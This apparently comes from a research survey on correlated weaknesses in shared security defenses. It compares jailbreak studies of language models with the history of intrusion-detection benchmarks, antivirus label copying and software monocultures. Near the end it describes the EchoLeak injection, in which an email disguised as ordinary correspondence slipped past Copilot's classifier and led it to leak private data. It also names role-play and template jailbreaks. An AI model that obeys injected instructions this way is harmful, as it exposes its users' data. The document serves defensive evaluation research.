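No published study seems to have done this, but Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, came close in October 2026. They used small models with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 25 different mixtures of text, three times per mixture. Each of these 75 base models then received the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Chang and colleagues sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to all 150 resulting models, 20 times each, and correlated how often each prompt worked on any two of them:

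| What two models have in common, besides their safety data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same mixture of text, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the initial training changed the pattern of weaknesses much more than changing the text did. When two models came from different runs, the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most successful on both in only 27% of pairs. This suggests that many deployers share weaknesses simply by building on the same base model.

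The paper's title slightly overstates the difference. The most successful 10% of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run. The automatic judge also counted many refusals as successes. It put the average success rate at 53%, but a check against human labels reduced that to 28%.

Since all 150 models were trained on the same safety data, the 0.779 in the last row could reflect that data as well as the difficulty of the prompts. Chang and colleagues also repeated the safety training of three base models with other public safety data. Models built on the same base model again correlated more strongly than models from separate runs. The difference was 0.178, compared with 0.175 under the original data. The importance of the base model therefore doesn't depend on one particular safety dataset.

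Both figures compare models that had the same safety data, so they don't measure how much sharing that data matters. The prompts also came from public collections, and the correlation covers shared successes as well as shared failures. Chang and colleagues have released their code and models, so a small version of the full experiment would mainly require separate attack corpora and a set of unpublished attacks.

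## Intrusion detection and antivirus: earlier defenses built on shared attack samples

Intrusion detection and antivirus software have a much longer history with shared attack samples than language models do. An intrusion detector watches a network or a computer and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Antivirus software checks files for malicious code. Researchers compared intrusion detectors on the same few recordings for more than a decade, while antivirus companies exchanged samples and could see one another's verdicts.

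### A simulated Air Force base

Some intrusion detectors look for the signatures of known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, so they might also catch new attacks. Testing either kind requires recordings of normal traffic with attacks mixed in, but few organizations will publish recordings of their traffic because these can contain employees' emails and passwords.

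DARPA, a research agency of the US military, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to make artificial recordings of network traffic. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* how they simulated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet in 1998. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail and browsing the web, and a few real machines simulated thousands. Some emails were random text with the same word-pair frequencies as about 10,000 real messages.

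The team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 kinds across seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. The attacks fell into four classes. Denial-of-service attacks overload or crash a machine, remote-to-local attacks let an outsider in, user-to-root attacks give an ordinary user full control, and probes scan for weaknesses.

Some attacks appeared only in the test weeks. At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the attacks that had been included in training, but missed roughly half of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. The new attacks may simply have been harder to detect. Still, Lippmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for ways to detect new attacks instead of adding to rule-based systems.

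A second evaluation followed in 1999. The 1998 recordings also became the dataset for KDD Cup 99, a machine learning contest. Its organizers turned the traffic into about five million training records, each summarizing one connection in 41 features, such as the number of failed logins. The training data had 24 types of attack, and the test data had 14 more. The KDD Cup 99 dataset became the most widely used one for evaluating anomaly detectors, according to *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* by Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues.

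### A detector that could not possibly work

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh complained that nobody had checked whether the artificial traffic would cause false alarms at a realistic rate. Real networks carry a lot of malformed but harmless data, which the simulation apparently lacked. The simulated traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh examined, compared with about 500 for one university building with about 100 workstations. The mix of attacks was also odd, with 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common in practice.

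Most of the attacks hit only a few machines, so a developer could have improved a detector's score by ignoring the other machines. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this. He said only "Perhaps and perhaps not" about whether the flaws had changed the results.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector "that could not possibly work". It checked a single byte of each request to open a connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that had not appeared in training. The best version used the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms.

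The detector worked because the simulated base heard from only 29 outside addresses in its attack-free weeks, so almost any attacker was a stranger. A real university server heard from 24,924. Several of Mahoney and Chan's more serious detectors scored an unfamiliar value as

score = t × n / r

where t is the time since the last anomaly, n the number of training examples and r the number of different values among them. In the simulation, n/r for sender addresses was 50,650/29, or about 1,750. On the real server it was 210,297/24,924, or about 8. For the same t, a new address therefore looked about 200 times more suspicious in the simulation.

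Another accidental clue was a counter in each packet that drops by one at each router. In several unrelated attacks, it had values that never appeared in normal training traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because Lincoln Laboratory generated the attacks and the normal traffic on different machines.

Testing on held-out attacks did not expose the problem. Mahoney and Chan chose promising bytes using the early weeks and tested them on the last two weeks, in which 40 of the 58 attack types were new. But the same simulator produced the new attacks, and they carried the same marks, much like the dataset clues that Fomin found in collections of prompts.

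When Mahoney and Chan mixed in traffic from the university server, the address detector detected no attacks. They then tried the same mixture on four more serious detectors of their own, allowing each 100 false alarms. They counted a detection as plausible if the detector reacted to something the attack required, such as a forged address.

| Detector | Caught in simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Caught in mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
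|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Across the four detectors, implausible detections fell 84%, from 156 to 25. Plausible ones also fell by about half, partly because real traffic sets off more false alarms, which use up the allowance sooner. The artifacts therefore explain much but not all of the original performance. Mahoney and Chan had only one source of real traffic, and they admit that their rules for what counts as plausible are somewhat subjective.

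### The same records many times over

According to Tavallaee and colleagues, these artifacts don't affect KDD Cup 99, because none of its 41 features records them. But in 2009 they found that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, made up over 71% of the test set, and normal connections made up another 19%. A detector that recognized those two floods and called everything else normal would be correct on about 90% of the test records but miss every other attack, including those that give an intruder control of a machine.

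Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard learning methods on three random samples each. All 21 classifiers were right on 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records, which left little room to show that a new method was better. Duplicate records could also lower a classifier's score. In a later run, one method scored only 65% on the original test, largely because it misclassified a single record that appeared many times.

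Duplicates weren't the main reason the test was easy. With only one copy of each record, all 21 classifiers were still right on 83% of the test. Tavallaee and colleagues therefore built a replacement, NSL-KDD, that also kept a larger share of the records some classifiers had got wrong. This makes NSL-KDD better at separating methods, but its scores are weak evidence of accuracy on a real network because they chose the mix of records to be difficult.

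The 21 classifiers also tended to misclassify the same records. On 589 of the 77,289 distinct test records, at most five of them were right, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. They had all learned from the same dataset, but it is unclear how much this contributed, because some records may be hard for any method and each method appears three times among the 21.

### Good scores that did not reach real networks

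Tavallaee and colleagues began by asking why few commercial products used anomaly detection, even though researchers often reported detecting 98% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%.

Part of the answer is that attacks are rare. Suppose a network has a million connections a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with those rates catches 98 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system almost unusable once it raised more than a few hundred false alarms a day.

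Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave further reasons in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing more of what it has already seen than at finding something new, and that unusual traffic on a real network is mostly harmless. An anomaly detector can't identify which oddities matter to its user. They also cited the serious consequences of errors and the shortage of good public test data.

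Researchers knew about the flaws but kept using the DARPA and KDD data "for lack of anything better" (KDnuggets, 2007). The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE now advises using even NSL-KDD only with reservations, if at all.

Newer datasets have had similar problems. CIC-IDS-2017, a popular successor with five days of simulated traffic, comes from the University of New Brunswick, where most of the NSL-KDD team worked. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found mistakes in how the dataset's makers generated traffic, grouped packets into connections, calculated features and assigned labels. They had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of the records. A year later, Lanvin and colleagues reported duplicated packets and attacks that weren't labeled as attacks. A detector can score well on such data by reproducing its errors.

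Intrusion detection therefore provides strong evidence that a shared test can mislead a whole field for years. It provides much less evidence about simultaneous failures in practice, because companies rarely deployed the detectors that researchers had tuned on these recordings.

### From the WildList to tests of behavior

Antivirus companies did deploy what they built from shared samples. In 1993 the virus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a list of viruses that volunteers, many of them at antivirus companies, had confirmed on users' computers. The magazine *Virus Bulletin* gave its VB100 award to products that detected every listed virus and raised no false alarms on a set of clean files. Testing against the list stopped products from earning credit for viruses that existed only in collections. But companies could get the listed samples before the test, so a perfect score mostly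 showed that a company had processed them.

Other testers used far larger collections. In AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010), 20 products scanned 1,224,732 malicious files, and 15 of them detected more than 96%. Products did much worse on unfamiliar files. In a comment on an article from the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a reader recalled tests from the same period in which most products caught only about 40% of previously unknown samples.

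Scanning stored files is a static test. In a dynamic test, the tester runs malicious programs on a computer with the whole product switched on, so that the product can also react to what the programs do. Harley's *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017) described slow progress toward testing whole products, but also a relapse into older habits, such as disabling parts of a product or using simulated malware.

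### Ten harmless files

VirusTotal is a website that runs an uploaded file through many companies' scanners and shows which ones flagged it. It also shares samples with those companies. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2017) calls it a "multi-directional threat intelligence feed" and lists as a myth the idea that it can be used to compare products.

In 2009, a German computer magazine created one clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to label it malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then ran a larger version, which it describes in *On the way to better testing*. It created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten, and repeatedly uploaded all 20. After ten days, other companies had flagged all ten mislabeled files, with up to 14 companies flagging a single file. Kaspersky showed the results to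 journalists in Moscow in January 2010. KrebsOnSecurity and others later confused the two experiments and credited the magazine with the ten files.

Kaspersky conceded that some of the flags probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files. The ten unlabeled files could have shown how many did, but Kaspersky did not report its results for those files.

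Kaspersky's Slovak rival ESET replied within days in *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010). ESET had not flagged any of the files. It pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two, and that at least one had called them merely "suspicious". It also mentioned a report that two products had begun flagging a trivial program built with the same compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. If the false labels caused this, those products had overfitted to a planted error by treating a harmless feature of the files as a sign of malware.

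Better evidence of copying came by accident a few weeks later. Panda Security had published a harmless file so that customers could check whether their software was working, and had set its own product to flag it. On March 20, 2010, Kaspersky's scanner labeled the file "Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl", after an unrelated malware family. By mid-May, 22 more scanners had flagged the file, 14 of them under the name Bredolab, including two that also used the suffix "djl". Companies that independently distrusted an unusual file would be very unlikely to all give it the same wrong name.

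Some of the 22 scanners belong to the same company, so the number of independent decisions is smaller. Kaspersky removed its mistaken label by early June, but that didn't correct the copies at other companies. A reader who later rescanned the file still counted 18 companies flagging it.

### Did the tests cause the copying?

Kaspersky blamed the tests for encouraging companies to copy each other's verdicts. A tester with a million samples can't examine each one, so many samples count as malicious because several scanners flag them or because they came from a reputable source. A company that correctly passes a clean file then loses points if its competitors have flagged that file, so it can raise its score by copying their verdicts.

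This is the clearest account from any of the older fields of how shared testing could make defenses fail in the same way. But the experiment showed only that labels spread, not why companies copied them. ESET blamed the failure to check samples and thought a good static test was better than a bad dynamic one. The two companies soon reconciled, and in *Cascading false positives*, on Kaspersky's site, researchers from both recommended dynamic tests with small, properly checked sets of samples.

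Antivirus companies have continued to copy one another's detections since the debate. In its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), AV-Comparatives complained that it increasingly sees companies flag a file because others do. This is some evidence against Kaspersky's hope that better tests would largely end the practice, though companies also have another motive to copy, since it takes less work than analysis.

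Attackers can also exploit a company's trust in other people's labels. Kaspersky told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked it into flagging files from the gaming platform Steam and two internet companies. Former employees accused Kaspersky of doing the same to its rivals, which the company denied. A false alarm planted this way could disable the same legitimate program on many networks at once, much as a fault in widely used software can.

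### How copying spreads misses

The experiments with harmless files showed companies copying one another's false alarms. None tested whether companies also copy one another's misses, which would be the closer parallel to a correlated blind spot in AI defenses.

It depends on what the follower does with the leader's verdict. Suppose that two companies, working independently, would each miss 10% of new malicious files and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. The second company can then follow one of three rules:

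| The second company's rule | It misses | Both miss the same malicious file | Both flag the same harmless file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only its own analysis | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Flag whatever either company's analysis flags | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Copy the first company's verdict | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Under the second rule, false alarms spread but joint misses don't increase, and the follower misses far fewer malicious files than before. Under the third, the follower also inherits the leader's blind spots. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that borrowing detections is dangerous mainly when it replaces a company's own search, or when a company assumes a file is safe because other scanners didn't flag it.

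Boris Sharov, then head of the Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity that the makers of some successful products mostly looked at what others were doing. That would put those products close to the third rule. But Sharov was talking about competitors, whom he didn't name.

### The case for sharing

A small antivirus company could not protect its customers on its own. Readers of KrebsOnSecurity estimated that more than 100,000 new samples appeared every day, too many for any one company to analyze. They argued that each company should classify some samples and trust the others for the rest. If ten companies split 100,000 samples, each would check 10,000, and all ten could block everything found that day. Kaspersky (2015) had complained about copying but still called trusted exchange of threat data critical to security.

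Companies can share samples without sharing verdicts. A company that receives a suspicious file can analyze it and reach its own conclusion, but a label alone gives it nothing to check. Sharov argued that a company that analyzes every file itself will never be fooled by a planted label. However, repeating every analysis loses most of the labor savings from sharing. As a compromise, a company could mark a file as only suspicious until someone has checked it. One company's online scanner had marked Kaspersky's harmless files this way, which ESET thought was possibly defensible in the short term.

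### Where AI attack corpora resemble these samples

The DARPA recordings most resemble tests in simulated settings, such as AgentDojo. In both, the same people built the environment and wrote the attacks, so a defense may pick up on their writing habits. Adding new attacks from the same people may not reveal this, just as the new attacks of 1999 did not expose the address detector. Mahoney and Chan's remedy of mixing in real background data would work for AI defenses too. With a company's permission, a tester could hide injections in its real emails instead of invented ones.

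Public jailbreak collections have an advantage over the DARPA data because many of their prompts come from people who were actually trying to get around a chatbot's refusals. But their labels are less certain than malware labels. Analysts can usually establish what a file does by running it, whereas it is a matter of judgment whether a chatbot should answer a toxicology student's question about poisons. Two guardrails that agree on that question may have learned the same debatable policy without either making a mistake.

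Copied labels are a risk for AI defenses when developers use one language model to label the training data for another. Like the antivirus company that copies every verdict, a guardrail trained only on such labels may inherit the labeling model's misses as well as its false alarms.

Sharing known attacks probably also helps AI defenders less than it helps antivirus companies. Once a company has a malicious file's signature, it can block every identical copy on its customers' computers. Malware authors respond by altering their files, which is one reason so many new samples appear each day, but each altered file still has to run and do its damage. A jailbreak only has to get a model to comply, and an attacker can reword it in seconds, so a list of blocked prompts stops only people who paste them in unchanged.

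## Software monoculture: what happens when many organizations run the same system

Organizations that run the same product share its flaws from the start, whereas antivirus companies had to copy one another's labels before their separate products made the same mistakes. Security experts call this a software monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, and have argued about its dangers for more than twenty years.

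### The case against Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Windows was itself a security risk. Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, has to find a flaw in each machine it reaches. If nearly all machines have the same flaws, an attack that works on one will probably work on the next.

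The main examples were two worms that had recently spread around the world, Nimda and Slammer. Nimda could get into a machine through any of five flaws. Slammer used only one, for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. An identical spare server protects a company if the first one breaks down by chance, but not against a worm that can infect both. Protection against the worm requires a different kind of server, just as a farmer needs a second crop to avoid losing everything to one blight.

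They also blamed slow patching. Microsoft had issued 39 important patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Many home users didn't understand them, and operators of critical systems feared that a patch would break something. Slammer's spread is therefore evidence of the risk of slow patching as much as the risk of identical machines. It also spread through Microsoft's database software, which only some Windows computers ran.

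The evidence in *CyberInsecurity* is thin for such a sweeping argument. Its publisher was a trade group that had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases. Geer and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones, but they based this on an assumption that flaws increase with the square of code size, rather than on a count of flaws.

Their proposed remedy was that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, which they thought "would moot monoculture risk". A simple model suggests otherwise. If each infected machine contacts k random addresses a minute, and a share s of those addresses belong to vulnerable machines, the number of infected machines at first grows as

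I(t) = I₀ × e^(kst)

Halving s doubles the time the worm takes to double in number. A worm that would have spread from one machine to a million in 20 minutes would take 40, still too fast for most people to react. The cap would also halve the number of possible victims, but an attacker could get around that by writing a worm that attacks both systems. Nimda had five ways of getting into machines, which shows that combining attacks was already practical.

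### Attacks that diversity makes worse

Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later criticized its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) for playing down the cost of diversity. Running two operating systems doesn't cost quite twice as much as running one, but a company with a fixed budget may end up with two badly configured systems instead of one that experts have locked down. He also thought two systems were little better than one, since the diversity that protects crops comes from hundreds of varieties.

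Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, two computer scientists at Cornell, had made a more detailed reply. (Schneider and Schneier are different people.) In 2007 the US Air Force was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and it asked for a workshop on the risks. The workshop's findings appear in Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. They sort attacks by the kind of mistake that lets the attacker in:

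| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of running identical systems | Effect of running different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Helps, because experts can perfect one setup | Hurts, because there are more setups to get wrong |
| Technology attack | A flaw in the program itself | Hurts, because every machine has the flaw | Helps, because fewer machines have it |
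| Trust attack | One machine's trust in another | Gives the attacker fewer ways in | Hurts, because any weak machine opens the way to the rest |

The last row is the least intuitive. Suppose four office computers trust one another completely, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one kind of system. If all four run the same system, the attacker gets in 10% of the time. If they run four different systems with independent flaws, the attacker gets into at least one of them 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴) and can then take over the others. Without that trust, running different systems would reduce the chance of the attacker breaking into all four from 10% to 0.01%.

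If two different guardrail classifiers check the same message, an attack has to get past both, so their differences protect the deployer. But if a company gives agents from three suppliers access to the same customer records, an attacker has to fool only one of the agents to reach them.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its identical desktops, mainly because participants believed configuration mistakes were the largest source of weakness. They had no figures to confirm this but said the US National Security Agency probably did. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easy mistakes were gone, and recommended artificial diversity as a defense.

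One form of artificial diversity puts the parts of a program at different, randomly chosen memory addresses on each machine. An attack that expects to find something at a fixed address usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. This is cheap because everyone can still buy and maintain the same product. It doesn't always work, though, and a crash is itself a serious failure if the program has to keep running. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defense.

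Language models don't yet seem to have an equally cheap equivalent. Repeating the safety training changed little in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and few deployers can afford to train a new base model.

The workshop also warned that a successful standard is itself a monoculture. If the weakness lies in the behavior a standard requires, every program that follows it correctly will have that weakness, and randomizing memory won't help. This complicates the case made by Geer and colleagues, who wanted common standards so that customers could switch away from Windows. Prompt injection may be this kind of weakness, since most companies' agents mix instructions with outside data.

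### Counting the flaws that operating systems share

Researchers can partly measure whether different systems have different flaws. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) used the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists known security flaws and the products they affect. They took the entries from 1994 to 2011 for 11 server operating systems and removed those that were vague, disputed or duplicated, which left 2,270 flaws.

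They then counted how many flaws each pair of systems shared. The last column below covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network and that were in the operating system itself, not in applications that came with it.

| Pair of systems | Flaws recorded for each | Shared flaws | Shared flaws, network attacks on the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
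| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 and 495 | 10 | 3 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

How many flaws two operating systems share depends far more on their family than on their brand. Of the flaws in Windows 2008, 84% also affected Windows 2003. Debian and Red Hat come from different organizations but are both versions of Linux, and 31% of Debian's flaws also affected Red Hat. Only about 1% of OpenBSD's flaws also affected Windows 2003. Of the 55 possible pairs of operating systems, nine shared no flaws, and 18 shared none of the kind in the last column.

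Few flaws affected many systems. Of the flaws in the last column's category, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more. Three of those seven were in TCP, the standard computers use to exchange data over the internet, and one of the three affected six systems. This fits the workshop's warning about standards, although Garcia and colleagues point out that operating systems also tend to reuse one another's TCP code.

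The totals also undercut the 15-fold difference estimated in *CyberInsecurity*. Windows 2000 had 495 recorded flaws, compared with 444 for Red Hat and 426 for Solaris.

But the database includes only flaws that somebody found and reported. Researchers look harder at popular products, so a rarely used system may appear safer than it is. When an entry lists several systems, it's unclear whether anyone checked each one, and if the flaw also exists in an unlisted system, that overlap goes uncounted. The database also doesn't show whether one attack program would work on every system listed. Garcia and colleagues call their results only prima facie evidence that diversity helps. They also cite a study of 2,356 security notices in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor, although that study included all kinds of software.

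Even if the counts are right, the supply of different systems soon runs out. Garcia and colleagues considered a service that runs on several servers and keeps working while attackers control some of them. Such a service usually needs 3f + 1 servers to withstand f compromised ones. It therefore needs four servers to withstand one compromise, and in their analysis they most often chose OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003. Withstanding four would take 13 different operating systems, more than they studied. Different releases of the same system can make up some of the shortfall, since many releases had no recorded flaws in common.

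### One faulty update on 8.5 million machines

Worms show how an attacker can exploit a monoculture, but the clearest recent example of a monoculture's scale was an accident. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack. It runs deep inside Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Many failed to restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop or delay their work. According to Plato's *Software Monocultures*, the outage crippled Delta's flights for days and the airline sued.

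The update was a small data file that described suspicious behavior to look for. It had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike had tested this type of file and used it for months without trouble, because the 21st field had always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The July file was the first with a specific criterion in that field. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

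All the tests passed because none of them touched the broken part, much as a defense can pass every test when a family of attacks is missing from the corpus. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program until others had tried them, but that setting didn't apply to these data files, which went to everyone at once. Sending the file to a few thousand machines first would probably have revealed the problem within minutes.

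The CrowdStrike outage crashed less than 1% of all Windows computers, although Plato, a consultant who defends monocultures, writes that it led many people to call for breaking up the Windows monoculture. The computers that crashed all ran CrowdStrike's program, and Windows computers with a different security product kept working. A component with a small market share can therefore cause enormous disruption if its customers include airlines and hospitals. A guardrail classifier that many large companies use could pose a similar risk, and it wouldn't show up in a count of which language models they run.

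The CrowdStrike failure shows how many organizations were exposed to one mistake. Because it was an accident, it doesn't show how likely an attacker would be to find such a mistake or what they would do with it. Someone who could break into 8.5 million computers might prefer to steal quietly from a few of them. The failure also doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's competitors have gaps in the same places.

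### How much new attacks matter

Worries about shared test sets mostly concern attacks that the sets don't contain. If attackers rarely use anything new, a defense that stops only known attacks may be good enough for most deployers.

Recent evidence from ordinary computer break-ins partly supports this. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how the attackers combined cheap AI models with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model search for and exploit weaknesses by itself. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none of the weaknesses were new. The NCSC thought that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

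The attackers also used familiar tools, which developers had originally built so that organizations could test their own defenses. A deployer who runs the same tools will therefore find many of the weaknesses that attackers would find, which is an argument for shared tests. The Slammer worm supports the same argument, because in 2003 it exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months.

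The number of known weaknesses is also growing quickly. Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Attackers can use each patch to learn where to look on machines whose owners haven't installed it.

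This evidence has limits. The NCSC learns mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, and it describes the current ones as noisy and easy to detect, so a new, quiet attack is more likely to be missing from its account. Older data are also less reassuring. Garcia and colleagues cite a study of two open-source projects in which attackers had exploited 34% of the flaws before anyone disclosed them.

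Attackers may not have needed anything new. The Air Force workshop pointed out that a capable government wouldn't waste a subtle attack where an obvious one works, and concluded that "today's attacks are not a good predictor for tomorrow's" (Schneider). New attacks may also be getting easier to develop. A week after its November account, the NCSC warned of a step change in what AI can do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted any flaw in the exercise, so the models presumably had to find their own way in.

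New attacks can matter even if they are rare. Suppose a share u of all attempts are new, a defense lets through a share a of the known attacks and a share b of the new ones. New attacks then make up most of the successful ones when

u × b > (1 − u) × a

As a defense gets better at stopping the attacks in public test sets, attacks outside those sets make up a larger share of its remaining failures. If it lets through 1% of known attacks and half of new ones, new attacks account for most of its failures once they exceed about 2% of attempts.

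The NCSC's account covers break-ins to ordinary computer systems, so it provides little guidance on how often attackers use new prompt injections. At least one prompt injection has got past a filter protecting a widely used product. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. Microsoft used a classifier to block injections, but Aim Security got around it with an email that seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned an AI. If the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, the email could make Copilot send private information to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

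Aim Security reported the problem privately, and Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. The case shows that a deployed filter can fail, but not that criminals were exploiting the failure. The monoculture also made the problem easier to fix, because all Copilot customers used the same service and Microsoft could fix it for everyone on its own servers, whereas Slammer's victims each had to install a patch.

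EchoLeak also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a new attack. Disguising an instruction as ordinary correspondence is an old idea, and the same approach beat guardrail classifiers in the retest of the twelve defenses. But the wording was new to Microsoft's classifier, so the attack got past it. Since rewording can revive an old attack, the NCSC's finding that attackers mostly reuse old methods is less reassuring for organizations that deploy language models.

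### Sharing a system and sharing a test

A monoculture of systems and a monoculture of tests are different problems, and an organization can have either without the other. Imagine two banks that each use a guardrail classifier:

| | Both banks use the same public corpus | Each bank uses its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same guardrail | They have the same weaknesses and overlook the same ones | They have the same weaknesses, but either may find one and warn the supplier |
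| They use different guardrails | They overlook the same kinds of attack, and fail together wherever both guardrails are weak | They have the fewest reasons to fail together |

CrowdStrike's customers ran the same program and relied on the same tests, carried out by its maker. Most of the argument about Windows concerned the difference between running the same program and running different ones. The question about public attack corpora mainly concerns the difference between relying on the same tests and relying on different ones, and the evidence on monoculture can't settle it. Garcia and colleagues counted the flaws that different products shared, but the database they used doesn't record how the makers had tested those products.

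Their counts suggest that a shared test is most dangerous when the products themselves are alike. A gap in a test leaves existing flaws in place but doesn't normally create new ones. OpenBSD and Windows 2003 had almost no known flaws in common, so if their makers had used the same incomplete test, it would mostly have missed different flaws in each. An attacker would still have needed a separate attack for each system.

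Language models from different companies seem to be much more alike in their vulnerabilities, since many attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked on several of them. A gap in a shared attack corpus is therefore more likely to leave two chatbots with the same weakness than a gap in a software test is to do so for two unrelated operating systems. Nobody has compared the two directly, so the size of the difference is unknown.

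The remedies differ too. A bank that buys a second guardrail from another supplier depends less on one product. But if it chose both because they scored well on the same public corpus, it still doesn't know how either handles attacks missing from that corpus.

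## The MLCommons benchmark and other tests that keep their attacks secret

A buyer could learn more about two such guardrails from a test whose attacks the suppliers have never seen. In October 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak test of this kind. It published the scores and method but kept the attacks secret. Gray Swan and the research organization FAR.AI also hold back most of their attacks. But in all three cases, many developers face the same test.

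### The same request with and without an attack

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) began with 264 plain harmful requests, called "seed" prompts, with 24 for each of eleven hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy violations and hate. They sent each request to a system unchanged, then in versions rewritten with jailbreak methods. A group of language models judged whether each reply broke the safety standard that MLCommons already used for its general safety benchmark.

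The main result is the Resilience Gap:

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of replies that the judge labels safe. A system with an NVR of 95% on plain requests and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points.

The test covered eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly to control who kept copies of the prompts. Across the eight systems, the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Nearly all of this came from the three smaller systems, whose average gap was about 21 points, so the five larger systems must have averaged a gap of roughly zero.

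Attacks made the most difference on topics where systems gave the fewest unsafe replies to plain requests. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe replies 1.56% of the time (three out of 192), and attacks raised this to 16.67%. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67% with attacks.

Role-play and template attacks worked best, with an average success rate of 35.7%. Encoding the request was among the least effective methods, although it was the attack that guardrail classifiers handled worst in *TRACE*. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can't comply with a request it can't decode.

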